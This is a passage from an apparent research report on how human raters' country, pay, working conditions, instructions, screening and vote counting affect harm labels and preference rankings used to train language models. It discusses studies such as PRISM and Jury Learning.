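These studies provide much more evidence about country than about pay. Of the eight datasets, only D3CODE records raters' socio-economic status. The others record education, employment, both or neither. In the 2023 analysis, Davani and colleagues still found differences between regions after accounting for status, so status did not fully explain them. But participants rated their own status, and a person in Ghana and one in Germany who both consider themselves comfortable may have very different incomes.

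D3CODE's researchers did not vary pay within a country. They paid everyone above the usual market rate for the task and followed local minimum-wage rules, so pay differed between countries along with culture. The participants were survey panel members who spent a median of 13 minutes on the task, whereas Sama's labellers in Kenya worked nine-hour shifts.

D3CODE also omits some of the countries most relevant to this report. It includes Ghana and Nigeria but not Kenya, and it leaves out the Philippines and Bangladesh, the home countries of many InstructGPT contractors.

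Pay can distort the record of where raters come from. Saakyan and colleagues note that people with more than one nationality may report whichever earns them the most on a crowd platform. Partly for this reason, they preferred country of birth when a dataset recorded it.

A developer who moves harm labelling from Kenya to the United States changes the raters' country, pay, vendor and probably education at once. These datasets suggest that the change of country alone could shift the labels somewhat, but they can't show how much the change in pay would add.

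## How far rater groups differ in choosing between answers

Groups that disagree about harm may still agree about which of two ordinary answers is better, since that choice also depends on tastes in length, tone and detail. The same person may also choose differently on another day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and repeated the task three days later. They chose the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is tiny, but it suggests that two people with identical tastes could disagree on about a third of comparisons.

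### Topics and judgements in PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links people's preferences between chatbot answers to detailed profiles of those people. Its 1,500 participants were English speakers born in 75 countries, recruited through the crowdwork platform Prolific. The British and American participants roughly matched their countries' populations by age, gender and ethnicity. All participants earned £9 an hour.

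The researchers asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial where they lived. The participant wrote the opening prompt, and up to four of 21 models answered it in 50 words or fewer. The participant then rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. Converting these scores into rankings removes the difference between generous and harsh raters.

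Participants chose their own topics, so two groups might favour different models because they asked about different things. Kirk and colleagues sorted the prompts into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, birthplace, ethnicity and religion predicted who raised each one. About 11% of the links they tested were significant at the 1% level, far more than chance would produce. Older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people did, and Americans asked more about abortion than people from any other region.

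Many people from different backgrounds nevertheless asked similar questions. In 84% of the small clusters of similar prompts, the participants were at least as diverse as a random draw. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious people contributed to a cluster about whether God exists. People's preferences still differed within such clusters, so differences in topic cannot explain all the disagreement.

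PRISM does not give an overall breakdown of how much rater groups differ because of the topics they discuss and how much because of how they judge the answers. Kirk and colleagues ranked the models separately for each group, using equal numbers of conversations of each type. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and Llama-7B seven places lower among those from Asia. Topics also affected the rankings. Zephyr-7B did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Balancing the types of conversation doesn't balance the topics within them. The seven-place shifts are also among the largest in the study, and rankings based on random samples of only 100 people varied considerably by chance.

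Participants gave lower scores to refusals, and somewhat lower scores to disclaimers such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". They gave higher scores to longer answers and answers that ended with a question. Together, the features of this kind that the researchers tested explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated small panels that each chose one existing model for everybody. Panels of 100 American men tended to choose models that suited the wider American sample less well than those chosen by representative panels. Panels of 100 white Americans did slightly better for the population as a whole but worse for people who were not white. No model was most people's favourite. Even the most popular one, shown beside three randomly chosen others, would be an American participant's first choice only 45% of the time.

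### Tastes that most participants share

Two years later, 530 PRISM participants returned to test models trained on their preferences. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) compared four models: an ordinary Llama model, one trained by DPO on everyone's pooled preferences, one that also adapted to each person's own preferences, and one given a written description of the user. Participants did not know which model was which.

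When participants chose between the models' first answers, they picked the personally adapted model 31.8% of the time, the pooled one 28.5% and the ordinary one 22%. After longer conversations, there was no significant difference in how often they ranked the adapted and pooled models first. Most of the improvement therefore came from preferences that participants shared. One was for longer answers, since an extra 100 characters in a first answer multiplied its odds of being chosen by about 1.57. The adapted model may also have had too little data to learn from, because PRISM contains a median of 19 comparisons per person.

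The returning participants also scored and ranked the same four conversations. They ranked their highest-scored conversation first only 68.8% of the time, so the same rater can give a different result depending on how preferences are recorded.

### Age, politics and ethnicity

Raters' preferences can differ more by age than by politics or ethnicity. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) analysed comparisons of 28 models by 23,404 people in Britain and the United States. The researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants. Each participant sent the same messages to two models at once and compared their replies.

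A model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it ranked second among the younger group and tenth among the older one. Participants chose their own topics, so older and younger people may have tested the models on different things. Many of the lower-ranked models were also too close to separate statistically, so a small difference in taste could move them several places.

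Participants also compared the models on "trust, ethics and safety", and declared a tie 65% of the time, compared with only 10% when choosing an overall winner. Ordinary conversations seem to offer few chances to compare models on safety, even though they give people plenty of other reasons to prefer one answer. If a pool ranked only answers from such conversations, its rankings would reveal little about its views on harm.

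### When no answer offers what a rater wants

Raters can choose only from the answers they see. Suppose a grieving user asks for comfort and a devout rater would like a reply that mentions faith. If all the answers are secular, the rater can only record which secular answer is best. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied this problem at Meta in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveying about 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

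Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or a wedding toast, and chose one of four short answers to each. Three of the answers represented the two ends and the middle of a scale of values, and the fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. For 70% of the prompts, the scale was one of the two on the Inglehart-Welzel map.

Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 1 for secular or self-expression values, 0.5 for the middle answer and 0 for traditional or survival values, then averaged each person's scores. Scores varied widely within each country, but their distributions were very similar across the five countries. The scales that separate countries in the World Values Survey did not do so here, perhaps because most of the prompts were not political.

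This analysis leaves out every choice of the default answer, and countries differed considerably in how often people chose it. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Translation may account for part of the gap, since the answers were originally in English. Whatever the cause, the value scores don't reflect this difference in which answers people preferred.

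Leaving out the default answers also makes people within a country look more varied in their values than they are, because each person's score then averages fewer choices. An American saw about 14 prompts on the two Inglehart-Welzel scales, or seven on each if the prompts were evenly divided. Removing 61% of the choices leaves about three per scale. If everyone picked at random from the other three answers, chance alone would give averages of three choices a standard deviation of about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

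The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 models and had GPT-4o judge the values in the answers. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were on the secular and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model average on both scales. Part of this mismatch is noise, because each model's score averages many more answers than a person's does.

A more direct test was to draw four answers from the same model, as developers often do when collecting rankings. On average, only 15% of these sets contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained one that expressed survival values. A rater who wanted a traditional answer therefore could not choose one in 85% of sets. If a model gives a traditional answer with probability *r*, the chance of at least one in four independent draws is 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, so an *r* of 4% gives the observed 15%.

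As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which each answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. To do this, they asked one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer to 53%.

They then tested whether negatively correlated answers help a model learn a preference. GPT-4o played a rater who always chose the answer closest to a given value, such as tradition, and the researchers trained Llama models on its choices. When the answers came from PRISM's original 21 models, the trained models expressed the value better than the untrained ones only about half the time, close to chance. When the answers to the same prompts were negatively correlated, the trained models did so about 70–90% of the time. Raters with very consistent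 values can therefore have almost no effect on a model if the answers they rank don't differ on those values.

Meta used this method to collect Community Alignment, a separate dataset of more than 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare how different groups judged the same answers, which they cannot do with PRISM. Annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour depending on their education and country, so the effect of pay would be hard to isolate.

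### Choices between courses of action

Groups differed much less in a study of personal advice. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), 550 raters judged 2,262 dilemmas, with ten raters per dilemma. In one, a manager who fears layoffs asks whether to admit this to an equally frightened team. Raters chose between two actions, one of which expressed a trait such as empathy or impulsiveness. The table shows how often raters in each group chose the action that expressed the trait.

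| Trait | American | English | Aged 18–34 | Aged 55+ | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 49% | 49% | 51% | 48% | 49% | 49% |
| Emotion regulation | 46% | 50% | 48% | 51% | 47% | 48% |
| Empathy | 42% | 42% | 47% | 42% | 41% | 43% |
| Impulsiveness | 41% | 43% | 43% | 41% | 42% | 42% |

About 93% of the judgements came from American or English raters, so the study can't show whether people in Kenya or the Philippines would choose differently. The averages in the table can also hide disagreement, because two groups could each favour the empathetic action 42% of the time but in different dilemmas. The raters chose what a person should do rather than which chatbot answer they preferred, so tone and length played no part.

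The models in this study again varied less than people. The researchers told ten models to recommend a single action and compared one response from each. On dilemmas that split the human raters evenly, average agreement among the models was still above 83%. Using models from several developers may therefore add little variety to the answers raters choose between.

### Experts and crowdworkers

DICES compared experts with crowdworkers on harm labels. The MultiPref dataset would allow a similar comparison for rankings. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it contains 10,461 pairs of answers, each judged by two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers. The annotators recorded which answer was better overall and which was more helpful, truthful and harmless.

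*ResponseRank* tests its models against the majority of the four votes on each pair of answers and ignores ties. If both experts prefer one answer and both crowdworkers prefer the other, the vote is tied, so the test would leave out the clearest disagreements between the two groups.

Experts also disagree among themselves. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts scored 60 emotional-support answers. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.80 on how soothing an answer was but only 0.40 on endorsement. They scored each answer separately rather than ranking them, but a gap between experts and crowdworkers would still mean little on a quality where two experts agree this weakly.

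### Comparison with harm judgements

Most of these results cannot be put on the same scale as those for harm. Petrova and colleagues measured differences in models' ranking positions, while Saakyan and colleagues measured how much of the variation between raters a group explains. Saakyan and colleagues analysed PRISM, but used its safety ratings rather than its preferences. Because each PRISM participant rated their own conversations, the small effect of cultural zone in those ratings may partly reflect differences in topic.

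The survey by Zhang and colleagues uses the same map of values as the harm studies, but it covers everyday requests instead of divisive comments like those in D3CODE. Raters' rankings might differ more between countries for answers about abortion or blasphemy than for productivity tips.

The findings that match most closely compare India and the United States. For debatable conversations in DICES, the estimated chance of a typical rater saying "unsafe" was 25 percentage points higher in India than in the United States. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, Americans chose the default answer 26 points more often than Indians did. The similarity of these figures is largely a coincidence, because the first is an estimate for a yes-or-no judgement and the second is a raw share of choices among four answers. They suggest that national differences in choosing answers can sometimes be large, even when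 the topic is not harmful.

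## What pay and working conditions do to labels

Two rater pools can label the same texts differently even if their members hold the same values, because one pool may be working against the clock or worrying about losing a day's pay while the other is not. Researchers have to rule out these differences in pay and working conditions before they attribute a difference in labels to values.

### How pressure can change a label

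Speed targets leave raters less time to read. Low pay can have the same effect. A worker quoted in *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* said people "will probably rush through" an underpaid task. Raters may also lack adequate training for a task. In *AWU-CWA and TechEquity*'s survey of American data workers, 87% said this happened regularly.

The effect on the labels depends on what hurried raters do. Suppose 20% of a pool, reading carefully, would call the joke about the collection plate hateful, and 80% would call a much cruder joke hateful. If three in ten labels become random guesses, the rates change to 29% and 71%, so the pool looks stricter about the mild joke and more lenient about the crude one. If hurried raters click "not hateful" instead of guessing, the rates fall to 14% and 56%, and a researcher could easily mistake the effect of haste for cultural tolerance.

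Fatigue and repeated exposure could change a rater's labels over time. After months of reading descriptions of torture, as Sama's workers did, a rater might find an ordinary insult trivial, or might become quicker to see a threat. Comparing the same rater's labels early and late in a shift or contract would help separate such changes from lasting values.

Raters who fear that a client will reject their work have a reason to report the client's opinion instead of their own. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, 2015) concluded from randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk that workers treat all pay as partly conditional, because they believe a client may reject poor work. This fear should make two pools' labels more alike, and hide differences in their values, if both pools know the client's rules well. If they have to guess what the client wants, they may guess differently. For example,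 a Kenyan rater might flag the priest joke only because she expects an American company to be cautious.

A rater paid by the task could also paste the text into a chatbot and submit its answer. Two pools that relied on the same chatbot would look more similar than they are, and their labels would reflect neither pool's values.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some ratings don't reflect a settled opinion. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions they have no view on, and give a different answer when asked again. The team looked for this pattern in PRISM and in *PluriHarms*, whose raters scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100.

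The researchers first compared scores that the same person gave to very similar items. One PRISM participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, someone gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Across three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent, the researchers found that the two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of the 281 comparisons and by more than 30 in 17%.

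The paper's most striking result uses a different measure. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance in random groups of the rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The researchers divided raters at the median ratio and simulated votes by panels of five. A prompt counted as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that removing the more inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

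The paper's appendix gives smaller counts. Panels of consistent raters reversed the verdict of panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, and panels of inconsistent raters reversed it on 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, so the headline figure may combine them. If so, removing the inconsistent raters reversed the verdict on only about 11% of prompts.

A careful rater can also have a high ratio. Suppose two raters' scores each have an average variance of 1,000 within random groups of five prompts. One rater scores five self-harm prompts 90, 90, 95, 100 and 100, for a variance of 25 and a ratio of 0.025. The other scores them 10, 20, 50, 80 and 90, for a variance of 1,250 and a ratio of 1.25. The second rater may be guessing, or may be distinguishing a worried parent's question from a request for instructions.

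The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes labels more lenient. But people who consider a whole subject off limits would score everything in it high, and so appear both strict and consistent. Filtering by this ratio could therefore exclude raters with more permissive values along with careless ones.

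Income did not predict inconsistency among the 97 PluriHarms raters in the analysis, and neither did age, education or politics. This is some evidence against assuming that poorer people give less reliable labels. But all the PluriHarms raters lived in the United States, and a person's income is not the same as their pay for a task, so the result is only weak evidence about a labour pool in Nairobi working to a quota.

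### Strain as a possible source of bias

Working conditions could also affect preference rankings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. The strain might carry over from labelling harmful text, or come from ranking answers to prompts about abuse or suicide. If the proposal is right, a model trained on these raters' choices should be unusually soothing when users are distressed, but not when they ask for ordinary facts.

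The paper gives an example of how a small shift in raters' choices could affect the model. If strain affects a fifth of the choices and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to pick the soothing answer in those cases, the overall rate rises from 50% to 53%. The reward model then scores the soothing answer about 0.12 higher than the other. With β at 0.1, as in the earlier example of the two jokes, a fully trained language model would give the soothing answer 77% of the time.

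If strain shifts raters' judgements in one direction, collecting more labels from strained raters would not remove the shift. Shared conditions would also make the shift harder to measure, because they would make raters' judgements correlated. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their judgements are only about as precise as those of 48 independent raters.

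All these numbers are illustrative. The paper presents a hypothesis and an audit plan but no data from raters, and its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation. Its planned pilot would test the proposed measures of tone by comparing three versions of Tülu 3 on 200 prompts. Because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tülu 3's training, the pilot could not link the model's tone to any human rater's condition. A direct test would need records of what each rater read and chose over time, which outside researchers generally cannot get.

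### Experiments that vary pay

Paying more usually gets more work done, but the size of the effect depends on the country. Medvedev, Davenport and colleagues (2024), in *The motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives*, asked people to say whether images showed a building, supposedly to help train an image classifier. Everyone received a base payment and could stop after ten images. Some also earned a few cents for every ten images they rated. The others got no extra money, but some of them were told that they were competing, helping a charity or being compared with a norm.

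The table shows how many more images people rated when they earned extra money. Two of the experiments also included an American group with higher pay, to match what the money was worth to workers in the other country.

| Countries compared | Increase in the first country | Increase in the second, same dollar pay | Increase in the second, adjusted pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and Britain | 20% | 110% | Not tested |
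| Mexico and the United States | 42% | 143% | 166% |
| South Africa and the United States | 67% | 127% | 155% |

The results contradict the assumption that people in poorer countries respond more strongly to money. Medvedev and colleagues also reanalysed an older experiment in which 5,526 American and 768 Indian workers on Mechanical Turk pressed two keys as often as they could. The advantage of money over other forms of encouragement was again larger among the Americans.

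A group that completes more tasks supplies a larger share of the labels. Suppose equal numbers of Americans and Mexicans rated the same number of images without a bonus. If a bonus increased the number of images rated by 143% among the Americans and 42% among the Mexicans, the Americans' share of the labels would rise from 50% to 63%.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Mason and Watts found in an early experiment on Mechanical Turk that higher pay increased the amount of work people did but not its quality, apparently because people who earned more also thought their work was worth more. Paying by quota produced better work for less money than paying by the piece. In *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research*, Auer, Behrend and colleagues (2021) paid 359 American workers the equivalent of $1.11 to $10.27 an hour to take the same tests. Pay had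 no substantial effect on attention or on how reliably people answered, but only 18% of the lowest-paid group came back for the second round, compared with 70% of the highest-paid.

Other experiments have found effects on quality. In *You Get What You Pay For*, Robertson and Yoon report that both the amount and the structure of pay substantially changed workers' effort and attention. In an experiment with 307 image annotators, described in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), clear rules and financial incentives improved the results but slowed the work.

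Differences between tasks may explain part of the disagreement. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that the early studies used fairly easy tasks, while later ones found gains on tasks where extra time or effort improves the answer. Ho found that bonuses, too, help only on tasks of this kind. If so, pay should matter more when annotators label a long, ambiguous story than when they label a one-line insult. Low pay may also lead people to spend less time reading. In *How to Minimize Dropout Rate on Mechanical Turk*, Litman examined 30 studies and found that low-paid workers spent less time on each question and gave up more often.

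Pay's effect on opinions is the most relevant to the question of values, and the best study of it detected no effect. For *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments*, Andersen and Lau (2018) paid 364 people $2, $4, $6 or $8 to learn about political candidates and vote in a simulated election. Between 63% and 68% of each group voted for the Democrat in the main race, with no trend by pay. The groups also did not differ significantly in age, gender, race or politics.

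With 70 to 99 people in each group, the study could have missed a real 10-point difference in votes. It also lasted an hour at most, so it cannot show what months of low pay do to someone's outlook. Pay may affect how people see the work. Medical Xpress' *Rationalizations by low-paid microworkers raise questions of ethics, rigor* (2018) describes a Penn State study in which lower-paid workers tended to make less effort and overestimate the importance of their work. That does not show that they would judge a religious joke differently.

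### Separating pay from country

In commercial labelling, wage, country, vendor and task usually change together. A developer that hires a vendor also gets that vendor's location, local wages, quotas and managers. The task often determines which vendor the developer chooses, since a firm that can hire people to read violent text may not be able to supply lawyers. OpenAI's contracts with Sama, for example, combined Kenyan workers, low wages and disturbing material.

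The value of a wage also depends on where the worker lives. *Design Activism for Minimum Wage Crowd Work* (Mankar, Shah and Lease, 2017) gives minimum hourly wages of $7.25 in the United States and about $0.28 in India. A task paying $2 an hour would therefore pay just over a quarter of the American minimum and about seven times the Indian one. Researchers can pay everyone the same number of dollars or adjust for the cost of living, but they cannot do both. Medvedev and colleagues therefore ran American groups on both kinds of pay.

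To isolate the effect of pay, a study needs at least two pay rates within each country. Suppose these shares of raters consider the priest joke hateful.

| Country | Low pay | High pay |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 50% | 40% |
| United States | 35% | 25% |

In the full table, pay accounts for 10 points of the 25-point gap between low-paid Kenyans and high-paid Americans, and country accounts for the other 15. Someone who saw only those two groups might attribute the whole gap to culture. The effect of pay could also differ between countries, as it did for the number of images rated, so researchers need all four groups.

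To isolate the effect of pay, researchers would have to keep the texts, instructions, language, time limits and rules for rejecting work the same, and recruit through the same vendor. Ideally, they would recruit raters first and then assign their pay at random, because advertising a higher rate could attract different people. Asking each rater to judge some texts twice would help show whether low pay made them careless. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of the items, which in their example adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Repetition would not catch a rater who misunderstands the instructions in the same way each time.

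Among Google's super raters, GlobalLogic's direct employees earned about $10 an hour more than subcontractors' employees for the same work in the same country. If both groups rated some of the same answers, Google could check whether their choices differed. Pay might not explain any difference, because the employers might also recruit or manage people differently.

Even careful comparisons between countries depend on knowing where raters are. Some tasks are open only to Americans, which gives workers elsewhere a reason to misreport their location or nationality. O'Brochta and Parikh's *Anomalous responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk* reports a survey of Indian workers on the platform in which 26% passed the questions researchers use to detect foreigners, and 3% claimed to be in the United States. If a tenth of an "American" pool were really Indian, and gave ratings typical of Indian raters,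 a true gap of 20 points between the countries would appear as 18. O'Brochta and Parikh found that Indian workers were more likely to report their location correctly when researchers dropped the requirement to be in the United States and admitted only workers with Mechanical Turk's "Master" status.

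## How instructions, screening and vote counting treat disagreement

Even if two rater pools hold different values, the difference may not appear in the final labels. The developer writes the instructions, decides who may do the work, checks the answers and merges several raters' labels into one. Any of these steps can shrink the difference, and some can enlarge it.

### Asking for an opinion or applying a rule

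Depending on their instructions, raters either give their own opinion of a text or apply a rule that someone else wrote. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first approach descriptive and the second prescriptive. Descriptive labelling suits a researcher who wants to know how people see hate speech, while prescriptive labelling suits a company that has to enforce a content policy.

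The researchers randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and gave each group different instructions for labelling the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instruction | Average agreement | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 74% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with only a short definition | 73% | 0.15 |

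Annotators given a short definition disagreed as much as those asked for their personal views, and on much the same posts. A developer that supplies only a brief definition is therefore probably collecting opinions, even if it thinks annotators are applying a rule.

If two pools apply detailed guidelines well, their labels should be nearly the same and will mostly reflect the values of whoever wrote the guidelines. The claim that pools imprint their own values is more plausible where developers ask for opinions or give vague rules. InstructGPT's contractors had to ensure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a contractor could not tell from this whether to follow company policy, community standards or their own judgement.

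The experiment varied the instructions, not the pools. It doesn't show that detailed guidelines would bring Kenyan and American raters equally close together.

### Where a rule leaves room for judgement

No set of guidelines covers every text. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) notes that experts can disagree even about criminal law, which is among the most prescriptive kinds of rules. Rules can also conflict. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that principles such as avoiding harm and respecting free speech do not settle in advance which should take priority in a borderline case, so the rater has to decide.

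In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often this happens. They took 21 principles from an earlier project on writing rules for chatbots with public input. They then had GPT-4o decide which answer each principle favoured in pairs of answers from Anthropic's harm comparisons and a second safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In the others, they favoured the same answer or neither.

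When the principles favoured the same answer, Anthropic's raters still chose the other one 28.9% of the time. Buyl and colleagues go too far in calling these choices arbitrary, because Anthropic had let its raters decide for themselves what counted as harmful, while GPT-4o decided what each principle required. The figure therefore measures how often the raters disagreed with GPT-4o's reading of principles they had not been asked to apply. Some of that disagreement may reflect the raters' values, and some may be mistakes.

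Raters can also apply the same rule differently depending on how the developer words the question. In *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues wrote four short codes, including a dress code and a comment policy for an online forum. Each code banned three features. Some Mechanical Turk workers said whether each feature was present, without seeing the code. Others read the code and said whether an item broke it. Since a single banned feature was enough to break the code, the two methods should have found the same violations.

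Asking people about features produced more violations than asking them to judge violations directly. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for school meals and pets. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they have to declare a violation, because a mistake could harm someone. Models trained on the feature labels also found too many violations. If a developer asked a Kenyan vendor to tick features and an American vendor to judge violations, the Kenyan pool could look stricter even if both pools had the same values.

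### Entry tests

Many developers test applicants before hiring them. The test's effect on a pool's values depends on how many of the questions are contested. Suppose half the applicants share the researchers' outlook. On contested texts, such as the joke about the collection plate, these applicants agree with the researchers 80% of the time, and the other half agree 40%. The test has 20 questions and a pass mark of 15.

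If all 20 questions are contested, about 80% of the like-minded applicants pass and fewer than 1% of the others do. If 12 of the questions are so clear that everyone answers them correctly, nearly all the like-minded applicants and 68% of the others pass. The others, who are half of the applicants, would then make up 41% of the people hired. OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT favoured applicants who agreed with its researchers on sensitive text, so it probably included some contested cases.

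Coyne argues that a company that wants to learn what the public thinks, or to give raters some authority over the model, should recruit a representative group and not grade them against its own answers. He also warns against presenting raters as independent while selecting them for agreement, because the company then appears to hand over responsibility that it has kept.

### Test questions and dismissed outliers

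After hiring raters, a developer can mix test questions with known answers into their ordinary work and remove those who get too many wrong. This catches people who click at random, but it also adds to the pressure on raters to report the client's opinion instead of their own. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labelling and concluded that workers in insecure jobs often give in to this pressure.

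Developers can also look for outliers, meaning raters who often disagree with their colleagues. But a careless rater may agree with the majority more often than a careful one. Suppose most raters in a pool consider 80 of 100 texts safe and 20 harmful. A rater who clicks "safe" every time agrees with the majority on 80 texts. A careful rater who flags the same 20 texts and 30 others agrees on only 70, so a developer removing outliers would dismiss the careful rater first.

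In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) found this problem in real data. They tested three common filters on two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified unreliable raters by other means. One was the American part of DICES, with the 19 unreliable raters put back in. The other was a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of whom were unreliable.

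Most of the unreliable raters gave answers that resembled everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, whereas the filters worked best against random clicking. On the survey, no filter classified raters more accurately than assuming that all were reliable. Removing more than about 5% of raters moved the average labels away from those of the reliable raters. A developer that dismissed the most unusual fifth of a pool would therefore probably lose many people who sincerely disagreed.

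*ARTICLE* (2024) proposes judging raters by whether they are consistent with themselves, which would protect those who consistently hold a minority view. But someone who always clicks "safe" is also consistent, so this test could miss the kind of careless rater that Fleisig and colleagues found easiest to recognise.

Peer review can also encourage developers to remove disagreement. In *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), dataset builders say that paper reviewers may take low agreement among annotators as a sign of poor data, even when the builders wanted a range of opinions.

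### Senior review

A senior reviewer can overrule raters but usually sees only some of their labels. *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier project in which raters explained their ratings in writing and arbitrators settled disagreements. Arbitration works well when raters are divided, but it can miss a view that nearly everyone in the pool shares.

Suppose three raters judge each text, and an arbitrator steps in only when they disagree. If half the pool considers a text harmless, the three will disagree 75% of the time. If 90% of the pool considers it harmless, they will disagree only 27% of the time, so the text will usually be labelled harmless without reaching the arbitrator, even if the company would have called it harmful. Reviewers also have to check labels on which raters agree to catch such cases.

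### Counting votes

Most developers that collect several labels for a text reduce them to one, usually by majority vote. If a share *p* of a large pool would flag a text, the chance that at least two of three randomly chosen raters flag it is

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

The first term is the chance that all three flag it, and the second is the chance that exactly two do. Suppose 30% of one pool and 60% of another would flag the joke about the collection plate. The table shows how often each pool's final label would be "hateful" under different rules.

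| Rule | First pool (30%) | Second pool (60%) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater decides | 30% | 60% | 30 |
| Majority of three | 21.6% | 64.8% | 43.2 |
| Majority of eleven | 7.8% | 75.3% | 67.5 |
| Any one of three is enough | 65.7% | 93.6% | 27.9 |
| All three must agree | 2.7% | 21.6% | 18.9 |

A majority vote widens this gap because it pushes each pool's labels towards that pool's majority view, and the two majorities disagree. If both pools lean the same way, voting can narrow the gap instead. When 10% of one pool and 30% of the other would flag the joke, a majority of three raters flags it 2.8% and 21.6% of the time, which reduces the gap from 20 points to 18.8. With eleven raters, the gap falls to about 8 points.

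Within the first pool, the same rule reduces the minority's influence on the labels. If the 30% who object are devout raters, their influence falls from 30% to 21.6% with three-person votes, and much further with larger panels.

The loss also affects safety classifiers. A classifier trained on individual votes blocked the joke at a cautious threshold of 0.25, whichever pool supplied the labels. Trained on majority labels from three raters, it would score the joke at about 0.22 with the first pool's labels and 0.65 with the second's, so the first pool's version would let the joke through. Switching to majority labels would therefore change what the filter blocks, even if the developer kept the same pool, instructions and threshold.

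Voting has a similar effect on preference rankings. When 60% of a pool prefers one joke to another, taking the majority vote of three annotators raises the preferred joke's lead in the reward model from 0.41 to about 0.61, which overstates the pool's preference.

### Keeping the votes and choosing a jury

The simplest alternative is to train a model on the whole distribution of votes, which preserves the size of a minority but not who was in it. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue that a developer often needs to know who disagrees. For example, if a comment concerns gay or transgender people, a developer may want to give more weight to raters from those groups.

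Their method predicts how each individual rater would judge a new comment. They trained it on 107,620 social media comments, each labelled by five people from a pool of about 17,000, on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The model combines information about the comment, the rater and the groups the rater belongs to.

The developer then chooses the make-up of a jury, such as six women and six men. The program randomly picks raters who match it, predicts their scores and averages them. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and takes the median result. It can also find the smallest change in the jury's make-up that would reverse the verdict.

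A standard classifier's predictions missed individual raters' scores by an average of 0.90 points. Adding only the raters' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their individual identities reduced it to 0.61. Most of the improvement came from the individual identities, which fits the finding that individuals differ more than groups in judging harm. The standard classifier's error was higher for Black raters (1.12) than for white raters (0.87), and the full model reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.60.

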